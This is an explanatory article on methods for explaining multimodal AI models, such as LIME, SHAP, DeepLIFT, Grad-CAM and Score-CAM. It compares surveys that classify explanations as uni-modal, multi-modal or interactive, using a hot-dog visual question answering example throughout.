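# Explaining large models: uni-modal, multi-modal and interactive explanations

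## What it means to explain a whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence develops ways to tell people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. A large neural network computes its answer from billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can print out every one of them without learning why the model answered "yes" to one question and "no" to another. Many current models are also multimodal, meaning that they take in or produce more than one modality, or kind of data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers four modalities: text, image, video and audio. The most familiar kind of multimodal model takes an image with text and responds in text.

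*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for explaining whole models by whether they produce a heatmap, a written reason, a combination of the two, or an interactive explanation. An example adapted from *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows how these differ. In a task called visual question answering (VQA), a model is given a photo of a hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", and it answers "no". A heatmap would colour the photo most strongly over the parts that did most to produce the answer, presumably the hot dog. A written reason would be a sentence such as "because it is a hot dog with toppings". A combination would give that sentence and also mark the hot dog in the photo. An interactive explanation would let the user choose what to have explained, for instance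 by clicking on the word "no" to see the image regions behind it.

### From a photo to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and does all further computation on those lists. Images have to be converted to the same format. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 does this. An image of 896 by 896 pixels first goes to a vision encoder, a separate network of about 417 million parameters, which divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes one list of numbers for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the 4,096 lists to 256, and a last step converts each one to the length that the language model expects. The results are called visual tokens, which *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating medical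 reports from images, compares to "visual words".

Each of Gemma's visual tokens corresponds to a square 56 pixels wide, so a method that scores visual tokens cannot produce a finer map. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the language model receives the tokens, so a token from the corner of the photo may carry some information about the hot dog in the middle.

DeepSeek (2026) uses the same chain of encoder, converter and language model in its V4.1-Flash, but reduces the number of tokens differently. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that most current multimodal models rely on an encoder trained beforehand. They also study newer models that drop the encoder and feed lightly processed image patches straight to the language model. Either way, the language model receives one sequence containing both the photo and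 the question.

It then writes the answer one token at a time. From the whole sequence it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and selects a token, say "no". That token joins the end of the sequence and the computation starts again for the next one. In symbols, token number $t$ of the answer comes from the distribution

$$p(y_t \mid \text{photo}, \text{question}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

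So "why did the model answer that?" is a separate question for each token. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) point out that in the answer "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", words like "woman" and "floral" refer directly to things in the image, while "the" and "is" mostly serve a grammatical purpose. A single heatmap for the whole sentence has to combine the explanations for all of these words.

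### The whole and its parts

Much research on multimodal models concerns their parts. Dang and colleagues survey work on tokens, embeddings, neurons and layers, which addresses questions such as which concept activates a particular neuron or what a particular layer does to the information passing through it. Correct answers to these questions can still leave the "no" unexplained. For example, a researcher may find a neuron that responds to fast food, but that neuron may have had almost no influence on the model's answer to this question. An explanation of the whole model relates the input (the photo and the question) to the answer.

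A whole-model explanation is defined by what it explains, and the method that produces it may use the model's internals. Dang and colleagues go too far when they describe such analysis as independent of any specific internal mechanism, and therefore applicable to any multimodal model. Their description fits a method like LIME, which only needs to run the model, but they also put DeepLIFT in this group, and DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through every neuron. (Both methods are discussed below.)

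A method can explain a whole model without explaining it for every input, and most of these methods explain one output at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) calls an explanation locally faithful if it matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained, and warns that features that matter for those inputs may not matter for others. An explanation of the "no" for the hot dog gives little assurance about a photo of a salad. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes an algorithm that selects a small, varied set of cases for the user to review.

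Heatmaps and written reasons are usually post-hoc explanations, which means that someone applies a further technique to a finished model to account for its outputs. The alternative is to design a model that people can understand without one. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts that people have names for and then computes its answer from those alone. Given the hot dog, it might predict "processed meat: yes, vegetables: few" and derive "unhealthy" from that. Dang and colleagues reserve the word "explainability" for the post-hoc approach and "interpretability" for the designed one, but usage varies. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats the two words as synonyms. It also cautions against assuming that a model is interpretable because it was designed to be. Some researchers had regarded attention weights, the numbers that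 determine how much each token draws on each other token, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The hot dog example shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

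The system that Park and colleagues built works in two stages. One network answers a question about a photo. A second network then takes the photo, the question and the answer, and produces a map of the relevant region and a sentence of justification. It learned to write such sentences from tens of thousands of reasons written by people. Suppose the first network hardly used the photo, and answered "no" because questions about healthy meals mostly had that answer in its training data. The second network could still write that the meal is a hot dog with toppings. That sentence would be true of the photo, and most people would give the same reason, but it would be wrong as an account of how the model reached "no". The second network does reuse some of the first one's internal computation, but training rewards a sentence for resembling a human reason and never checks it against what decided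 the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point for vision-language tasks that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way.

Asking people to rate explanations does not help here. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the raters knew how the model had reached its answer, nobody would need the explanation. It is also not enough that users do better with explanations than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

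Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input. If a heatmap marks the hot dog as decisive, then covering the hot dog should make "no" less probable (comprehensiveness), and keeping only the hot dog should preserve the answer (sufficiency). But a photo with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviews the existing tests and concludes that each is a proxy with its own assumptions, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs.

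### Scoring the input: LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Three influential methods from 2016 and 2017 predate today's multimodal models. Dang and colleagues include them as background, but much later work either builds on them or offers alternatives to them.

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model around one input. Applied to the hot dog, it would cut the photo into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It would then produce many copies of the photo with random super-pixels greyed out, run the model on every copy, and record how probable "no" was each time. Finally it would fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which super-pixels were present, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of the linear model are the explanation.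 Formally, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the model to be explained, $g$ is the simple model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ in imitating $f$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ small enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten known features for each decision, and it recovered over 90 percent of those features. They also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them, and it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful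 because they showed that the classifier had a bad reason for predicting "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues also note that LIME can miss some reasons. If a model labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", greying out super-pixels will not reveal why, because the tone is not in any one patch.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, compares the input with a neutral reference input. It was a response to a problem with testing one feature at a time. Suppose the sausage alone would be enough for a "no", and so would the bun. Cover either one and the answer stays the same, so both appear to be irrelevant. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs but stops growing when the sum reaches 1. With both inputs at 1, setting either to 0 changes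 nothing. Measured against a reference where both are 0, however, the output has risen by 1, and DeepLIFT credits each input with half of the rise. Its scores always add up to the full difference,

$$\sum_{i} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the change in the output relative to the reference and $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the share that goes to input $i$. The method works these shares out layer by layer, from the output back to the input, in a single pass. That makes it far cheaper than running the model on thousands of altered copies. The price is that somebody has to choose the reference. For handwritten digits an all-black image is the natural choice, since the background is black anyway. For a photo of lunch it is much less obvious, and a black image, a blurred copy and an empty plate could each lead to different scores.

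Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods all produce the same kind of explanation: a base value plus one score for each feature present. They then asked what such scores should satisfy. The base value and the scores should add up to the model's output. A feature that is missing from the input should score zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other features are, its score should not go down. Only one set of scores meets all three conditions, and game theorists had known it since the 1950s as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members:

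$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset of them that excludes feature $i$, and $f_S(x_S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are available. The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. If features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The Shapley value is therefore the change in output from adding feature $i$, averaged over all possible orders.

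SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for these values when $f_S(x_S)$, the output with only the features in $S$ available, is defined as the output one would expect knowing those features and nothing about the rest. Computing the values exactly is infeasible for an image, because 256 visual tokens form $2^{256}$ possible groups, more than $10^{77}$. People instead estimate them from a sample of groups, and Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if a specific formula replaces its weighting of the altered copies. Their estimates usually also assume that features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photo are not. Sun reports that researchers have since adapted LIME, Shapley methods and related methods to current language models and to answers of more than one token.

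All three methods give one number per feature, which limits how well they can explain a multimodal model. The answer "no" is a joint effect of the hot dog and the question about healthy meals, since neither produces it alone. A Shapley value divides a joint effect among the features without showing that they had to occur together.

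## Sorting explanations by what they show and what the user controls

LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP produce numerical scores, and a developer must decide how to present them. The developer can show scores for the parts of a photo as colours over the image, and scores for the words of a question as shading on the text. The developer can also add a written sentence, or let the reader click on one word of the answer to see the scores for that word alone. Dang and colleagues classify explanations of whole models by choices like these.

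### The scheme and its table

At the level of the whole model, which they call the architecture level, Dang and colleagues separate design, as in the concept bottleneck model, from analysis, which explains a model as it stands. Analysis has three main classes:

- A uni-modal explanation comes in one modality, mostly the image.
- A multi-modal explanation combines modalities, usually image and text.
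- An interactive explanation responds to a user's commands or preferences.

The survey has two titles, one of which begins with "Towards". The preprint's public record uses the shorter title and lists a single version, submitted on 3 December 2024. Dang and colleagues cite the same preprint on their project page. Neither source suggests that the scheme changed with the title.

An overview table in the survey lists 21 methods published between 2014 and 2024. Two of its columns decide where a method goes. One gives the explanation type, which is the form of the output, such as a heatmap, a mask that cuts an object out of the image, or a text. The other gives the control signal, which is whatever the user supplies to steer the explanation. In condensed form the table looks like this:

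| Group | Methods | Explanation type | Control signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 3 | left blank | none |
| Uni-modal | 9 | heatmap, in one case with a synthetic image | none |
| Multi-modal | 5 | heatmap, mask or marked region, with a sentence or with scores for words | none |
| Interactive | 4 | generated images, or image and text together | a selected pixel, a selected token or a prompt |

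The feature attribution group consists of LIME, DeepLIFT and SHAP. Their explanation type is blank, which makes sense because these methods return scores that a developer can show as a heatmap, bar chart or list.

The five multi-modal methods use text in two different ways. Three generate a sentence and show it with a marked part of the image. The other two, DIME and a method by Chefer and colleagues, score words already in the input. A generated sentence can give a reason, such as that the meal contains processed meat, whereas a score on the word "healthy" shows only that the word mattered, and the reader has to work out why.

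### A sorting procedure

Dang and colleagues do not give an order for applying the two columns, but their placement of one method implies it. LVLM-Interpret, a tool for inspecting models that take in images and text, returns both a heatmap and scores for text. If the number of modalities came first, it would belong with the multi-modal methods. Dang and colleagues list it as interactive, so the control signal must take precedence. That gives the following procedure:

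1. Set aside the input whose output needs explaining. If the explanation also depends on something else that the user selects, edits or asks, it is interactive.
2. If it does not, count the modalities in which the explanation appears. One makes it uni-modal, and two or more make it multi-modal.

The user of a VQA system always types a question, so the original input does not count as a control signal. "Is this a healthy meal?" is simply part of what the model has to answer. If the user then changes the question to "Is this a tasty meal?" to see what difference the word "healthy" made, the edited question does count. Diffusion Explainer, one of the four interactive methods in the table, works this way. It shows how the image generator Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture, and users compare the pictures that different prompts produce.

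Grad-CAM finds which regions of an image raised the score of a chosen output. For the hot dog question, it produces a heatmap over the photo. The user supplies only the photo and the question, and the explanation is an image, so Grad-CAM used on VQA is uni-modal.

Somebody has to choose the output that Grad-CAM explains. The obvious choice is the model's own answer, "no", but the method can also map the evidence for "yes". The explanation is static if the developer fixes this choice in advance, and interactive if users can pick from a menu of possible answers next to the photo. One algorithm can therefore end up in two classes, because the procedure sorts methods by how they are presented to the user. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying distinction between method and presentation to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which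 divided the work on explanations into generating them and presenting them through an interface.

*Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) describes a bird classifier by Hendricks and colleagues (2016) that explains its answers in writing. The model names the species in a photo and writes a sentence about the features that set that species apart from others, which makes the sentence more specific than an ordinary caption. The explanation is uni-modal because it comes in one modality and the user again supplies nothing extra. The Grad-CAM heatmap belongs to the same class, although it is a picture rather than a sentence.

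Paired image and word scores, such as those from the method by Chefer and colleagues, would highlight the hot dog in the photo and the word "healthy" in the question. This explanation is multi-modal because it shows two modalities and takes no control signal from the user. LVLM-Interpret is classified as interactive at the first step because the user selects a token of the answer and the explanation changes with the selection.

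### Three counts of modality

The procedure counts only the modalities in which the explanation appears. Two other counts are easy to confuse with it. A model takes in some number of modalities, and an explanation may cover the influence of all of them or only some. When people call an explanation "uni-modal", they could have any of the three in mind, and the four methods come out differently on each:

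| Method | Modalities the model takes in | Modalities whose influence the explanation covers | Modalities of the explanation itself | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VQA | 2 (image, text) | 1 (image) | 1 (image) | uni-modal |
| Written reason for an image classifier | 1 (image) | 1 (image) | 1 (text) | uni-modal |
| Paired image and word scores | 2 (image, text) | 2 (image, text) | 2 (image, text) | multi-modal |
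| LVLM-Interpret | 2 (image, text) | 2 (mainly image, also text) | 2 (image, text) | interactive |

The middle count matters most for Grad-CAM on VQA. The model reads a photo and a question, but the heatmap covers only the photo. It can show that the hot dog mattered more than the napkin, but not how much the photo mattered compared with the question. Suppose again that the model says "no" to nearly every question about healthy meals. The heatmap could still be brightest over the hot dog, and a reader who thought it explained the whole answer would miss that the answer came mainly from the question.

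A uni-modal explanation can also cover only the question. Rodis and colleagues report that researchers have applied Integrated Gradients to VQA to find the question words that mattered for an answer. This method adds up how sensitive the output is to the input at many steps between a neutral reference and the actual input. For the hot dog example, it might highlight "healthy" in the question. The procedure puts this explanation in the same class as the Grad-CAM heatmap, though the two cover different parts of the input. A user who wanted to know whether the model had used the photo at all would need both, with their scores on a common scale.

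An explanation written only in text can still refer to two modalities. For example, "The question is about health, and the photo shows processed meat" refers to both the question and the photo. So an explanation that appears in a single modality may be more complete, in this respect, than its class suggests. The middle count records which inputs an explanation is about, not whether the explanation is faithful, and an explanation can be wrong about every input it mentions.

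The counts also depend on what each survey treats as a modality. Dang and colleagues classify shaded words as text, although readers take in the shading at a glance, much as they would a heatmap. Rodis and colleagues count graphs and tables of data as modalities. Cappuccio and colleagues count sound and touchable objects, and list "natural language" separately from "text". These differences have little effect on the four examples, but they mean that totals from different surveys are not directly comparable.

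### Crossing the model's modalities with the explanation's

Rodis and colleagues combine the first and last of the three counts. They get four classes by asking whether the model's task involves one modality or several, and whether the explanation does. The bird classifier with its sentence has a unimodal task and a unimodal explanation. An image classifier that returns a heatmap with a sentence has a unimodal task and a multimodal explanation. VQA with a heatmap has a multimodal task and a unimodal explanation. Park and colleagues' system, which returns a map and a sentence, has a multimodal task and a multimodal explanation.

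This scheme separates Grad-CAM on VQA from the written reason for a bird, two cases that Dang and colleagues put together. But it does not use the middle count, so a heatmap over the photo and a highlighted question still fall into one class, as do paired scores and a sentence with a marked region.

The two surveys also differ in which explanations they cover. Rodis and colleagues study multimodal explanation, which requires more than one modality in the model, in the explanation, or between the two. Their class of unimodal task and unimodal explanation therefore admits only explanations in a different modality from the input, such as a sentence about a photo but not a heatmap over it. Going by the tasks that Dang and colleagues list, six of their nine uni-modal methods explain image classifiers with images, so the other scheme would exclude them. The remaining three are Grad-CAM when used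 for VQA or captioning, U-CAM for VQA, and gScore-CAM for CLIP, a model that matches images with texts.

Image captioning shows that even counting a model's modalities can be hard. A captioning model receives a photo and writes a description. Rodis and colleagues define a multimodal task as one where the model takes in several modalities, yet they class heatmaps for captions under multimodal tasks. This is defensible because the model also takes as input the words it has already written before it adds the next one. But by that reasoning, the bird classifier would become multimodal if it wrote out the species name token by token.

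### Control as a dimension of its own

Dang and colleagues classify a method that accepts a control signal as interactive, rather than as uni-modal or multi-modal. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, instead classifies each explanation both as unimodal or multi-modal and as interactive or non-interactive, depending on whether the user can tailor it or request more. This gives four combinations, and Dang and colleagues' table contains examples of all of them. Grad-CAM is uni-modal without control, and paired scores are multi-modal without control. Diffusion Explainer is uni-modal with control, since the table lists generated images as its only output. LVLM-Interpret is multi-modal with control, since it shows image and text.

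The literature Rodis and colleagues reviewed confirms that explanations with any number of modalities can include user control. They treat "interactive" as one of many techniques, and methods with that label appear in three of their four classes. In one such method, by Aakur and colleagues, a network processes a video and produces a graph of the objects and actions it detected. A question-answering program then lets the user ask about the graph and the video. The graph is an explanation by itself, and being able to ask questions gives the user control.

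Schneider also distinguishes static from dynamic explanations. A static explanation has the same structure for every input. A heatmap, for example, always assigns a value to every pixel. A dynamic explanation covers different things for different inputs. A written explanation of one generated image may discuss the colour of a car, while that of another may trace a snowy landscape to the word "bright" in the prompt. A dynamic explanation is not necessarily interactive, since the method determines what it covers and the user may have no say.

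*A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) merges the terms of more than 50 earlier surveys. It calls a system interactive if a person can either explore the model's workings and reasons step by step or correct the system, for example by relabelling data or constraining how it learns. The procedure above does not cover correction. Someone who sees that the hot dog model relies on the word "healthy" and retrains it on better data has changed the model, so any later explanation will describe a different model. A control signal changes only the explanation. This distinction is useful when judging a tool, because a user may be able to explore a model freely but have no way to fix the problems they find.

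Cappuccio and colleagues likewise recorded modality and interactivity separately when they reviewed 146 papers on explanation interfaces. They counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. Visual explanations were the most common form, with 76 cases, followed by text with 50. Only 4 systems worked with multimodal data, compared with 61 for tabular data and 26 for images. The two-to-one majority for interactive interfaces can't be generalized to all explanation research, because the reviewers searched for papers containing "interface" or words beginning with "interact", and kept only those with a user study. Research on heatmaps that never became part of an interface was unlikely to be included. The review does show that a classification needs to cover user control, since researchers who test explanations on people very often provide it.

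### Why classifications of explanations conflict

Such disagreements are common in the field. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways to classify methods. Some authors sort methods by how they work, for instance by whether they alter the input or use the network's structure. Others sort by the result, such as feature scores, a simpler stand-in model or a set of examples. A third group describes each method along several dimensions, such as whether it explains one prediction or the whole model. The rest mix these approaches.

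LIME takes its feature scores from a simple stand-in model. Speith found it classified in different papers as "surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" or "feature importance". All three labels are correct, and the first two name the same category, but a newcomer could easily take them for three competing views of what LIME does.

Two papers classified DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues classed DeepLIFT as based on altering the input and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller classed Integrated Gradients as altering the input and DeepLIFT as using the network's structure. Each method has both features. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference and passes scores back through the network, while Integrated Gradients computes gradients at a series of altered inputs. The authors had to pick one feature for each method because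 their categories did not allow for both.

Speith is most critical of the mixed approach, which often lists simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as if they were mutually exclusive, although LIME can belong to all four. The scheme of Dang and colleagues has the same weakness on a smaller scale. According to the caption of their figure, they classify "based on explanation modalities and control signal acceptance". Combining these two criteria in a single list of three classes makes it look as though an explanation could not be both interactive and multi-modal.

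The form of the output is also largely independent of how a method works. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts methods into numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed. Speith reports that it classes SHAP as numerical, DeepLIFT as visual and LIME as mixed. All three methods assign scores to features, however. A reader who knows a method's output class therefore knows what form of explanation to expect, but almost nothing about how the scores were computed or how far to trust them.

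Speith proposes keeping the dimensions separate, with the form of the output as one of them, and letting a method have several labels in a dimension where necessary. Research on multimodal explanation has since moved in that direction. *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026) organises 155 publications by overlapping labels for the data, the model, the technique and the field of application.

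### A class without text, and two meanings of "interaction"

The scheme also lacks text-only examples of uni-modal methods, since all nine in the table produce images. The definition says only that uni-modal explanations are "mostly" for images, so a sentence on its own also qualifies. Text-only examples were not hard to find by 2024. Besides the bird classifier, Rodis and colleagues describe a method that explains in words why a bird does not belong to some other species, by naming features missing from the photo.

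The omission matters more for language models than it would for image classifiers. Schneider points out that language models can explain their own outputs without a separate explanation method. Someone who asks a multimodal chatbot why it called the hot dog unhealthy will usually get a paragraph of text. A reader who knew the uni-modal class only from the table would think it meant heatmaps and would not classify that paragraph as uni-modal.

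Such a paragraph can also be uni-modal or interactive, depending on whether the user steers it. If a developer appends "explain your answer" to every question, the user has not steered anything, and the explanation is uni-modal. If the user can follow up with "would it be healthy without the bun?", the explanation depends on what the user asked and becomes interactive. Chatbots allow both, so the procedure has to classify each particular use of a chatbot.

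MAIA, at the interactive end of the table, is hard to call a whole-model explanation. It is an automated agent that runs explanation tools in response to a user's prompt, but it is listed in the table as explaining single neurons. As the earlier example of a neuron for fast food showed, an explanation of one neuron may have little to do with why the model answered "no".

More confusingly, Dang and colleagues open the survey's passage on interactive explanation with nearly twenty works that involve no user. These works study the joint effects of input variables, which the literature calls interactions, and they seem to have been included because the words are similar. Some measure these effects with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that isolates what a group of inputs contributes only as a complete group.

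Joint effects and user control are unrelated. The photo and the question about healthy meals jointly affect the answer even if nobody asks for an explanation. A user who clicks on "no" and gets a heatmap has received an interactive explanation, but the heatmap may not show any joint effect. DIME, as Rodis and colleagues describe it, separates what each modality contributes alone from what the modalities contribute in combination, and applies LIME to each part. It therefore explains interactions in the technical sense, but it takes no control signal. Dang and colleagues classify it as multi-modal, as the procedure does.

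The table lists none of the works on joint effects among the interactive methods, so the mix-up does not affect the classification. But readers who rely on the text could conclude that interactive explanations are a branch of game theory, or that clickable tools reveal how inputs combine. The passage also covers GANSpace, which finds directions inside an image generator along which a user can vary the picture. The user has control, but over the model's output, and GANSpace is missing from the table too. Schneider also uses "interaction" for the whole exchange between a person and a model, such as a price negotiation, and treats explaining that exchange as a separate task.

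### The case for three classes

Schneider's two dimensions describe the methods more accurately than the three classes do, and they are hardly more difficult to use. The three classes are still worth keeping because people reading an explanation can see right away whether it is a picture or text, whether it has two things to compare, and whether they can click on anything. They need documentation and some technical knowledge to find out whether it comes from gradients or from altered inputs.

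Speith considers sorting by result especially useful for people who have to choose a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Text is a poor choice when decisions have to be quick, because it takes time to read, and Speith cites Vilone and Longo's view that numbers suit experts better than laypeople. In a multi-modal explanation, the sentence may mention toppings while the colours are on the napkin, and the reader also has to decide what to make of the mismatch.

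Giving users control over an explanation changes their situation more than adding a modality does, which is a reason to apply the control test first. Every reader of the hot dog example sees the same fixed heatmap, and a researcher can check it for faithfulness. With an interactive explanation, two users may select different tokens and form different impressions of the same model. What they learn depends partly on whether they thought to select the right thing. Schneider gives a reason to expect more interactive explanations. A yes-or-no classifier makes one decision that might need explaining, whereas a generated image involves so many that no user could take in the reasons for all of them. Somebody has to choose which decisions to explain, and the user often knows which ones matter.

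A classification with too much detail no longer gives an overview, which is Speith's objection to a list by Sokol and Flach with more than 30 dimensions. Schneider criticises the usual categories of explanation methods as "not conceptually clean" but still uses them because readers know them. Schwalbe and Finzel are more critical of classifications that only divide a survey into chapters, and the same criticism could be made of the three classes uni-modal, multi-modal and interactive. These classes work well enough as headings if the label for an interactive explanation also gives its modalities, as in "interactive, image and text" for LVLM-Interpret and "interactive, image" for Diffusion Explainer.

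## Explanations in one modality: heatmaps over the image

The nine uni-modal methods in Dang and colleagues' table all produce heatmaps. The best-known ones take the maps that a network already computes, give each one a weight, and add them up, a procedure researchers developed for image classifiers. Methods for models that write sentences grew out of this procedure, but they also have to deal with the fact that each word of an answer may have different causes, some of which are other words.

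### Grad-CAM step by step

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, and the grid of its responses is a feature map. In later layers the patterns become more complex, up to parts of objects, while the grid still preserves their rough positions. For this reason Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where the grids in their main examples have 14 by 14 cells. To explain the answer "no" to the question about the hot dog, the method works as follows:

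1. Run the model and take the raw score of "no", before the model converts scores into probabilities.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of that score, meaning how fast the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map. The average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the photo and colour it in.

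In symbols, with $y^c$ for the score of output $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in a map,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr),$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

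Suppose the network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to the sausage in the top left of the photo and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to some lettuce in the bottom right and has a weight of −0.2, because lettuce makes the answer "no" less likely. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.0&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1.0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

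The lettuce counted against "no" more than half as strongly as the sausage counted for it, but its corner of the heatmap is now as blank as the two corners where the network found nothing. A reader therefore can't tell evidence against the answer from irrelevant parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want to show what supports the chosen output. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other things too and located objects less well.

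Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the model and part of a backward pass. It can explain the score of a class, a word in a caption or an answer to a question. Its maps are coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues add finer detail by multiplying them by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that highlights individual pixels but gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog" when a photo contains both.

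### Where the weights come from

Grad-CAM generalises the earlier method of class activation mapping (CAM), which uses no gradients. CAM works only on networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight into the final layer. That layer has a learned weight for each map and class, which CAM reuses. To use CAM on a different network, one has to rebuild and retrain it. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, a network rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.4 percent of test images, compared with 30.4 percent for the original.

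In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) objected to gradients for two reasons. First, a gradient can vanish where a feature has had its full effect on the score, the problem DeepLIFT was meant to solve. Second, maps with large weights can contribute little. In one of their examples, the map over an animal's head had the largest of three weights, yet showing the network only that part of the image raised the score least. They suspect that averaging the gradients is part of the cause. If the gradients for the sausage map were 0.8 in the top left and 0.4 in the other three cells, the average would be 0.5, although the gradient is 0.8 in the only cell where the map is active.

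Score-CAM finds the weights by testing each feature map on the model. It enlarges the map to the size of the photo, uses it as a mask that keeps the photo where the map is bright and darkens it elsewhere, runs the model on the result and records the score. A formula then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues tested this on 2,000 images by blanking out half of each image according to the heatmap. The probability of the original class fell by 31.5 percent on average with Score-CAM's maps and by 47.8 percent with Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM removes evidence against the answer from its heatmap, but Score-CAM can show it as weak evidence in favour because every weight is positive. The lettuce in the example would therefore be faintly coloured.

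Score-CAM is slow because it runs the model once per feature map. One version of CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, has 3,072 feature maps in its last layer, and Score-CAM took 56 seconds per image on it. *gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) ranks the maps by their average gradient and tests only the top 300, which takes 7 seconds. Chen and colleagues then drew a box around the brightest region of each heatmap and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with the true box around the object. On photos of everyday scenes, gScoreCAM succeeded in 20.8 percent of cases, Score-CAM in 20.4 and Grad-CAM in 11.6. Testing 300 maps chosen at random still succeeded in 18.6 percent, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM came from testing the maps rather than from using gradients to choose them. They also found that about 47 percent of Grad-CAM's weights on CLIP were negative,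 so discarding negative values is a significant step on a model like this.

### Relevance propagation and mask optimisation

Relevance propagation is one of two other approaches that do not use weighted feature maps. It starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the image. If a neuron holds 6 units of relevance and got two thirds of its input from one neuron and one third from another, those two receive 4 and 2 units. The method resembles DeepLIFT but does not compare the input with a reference. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for attention-based models, now often serves as a baseline for newer methods.

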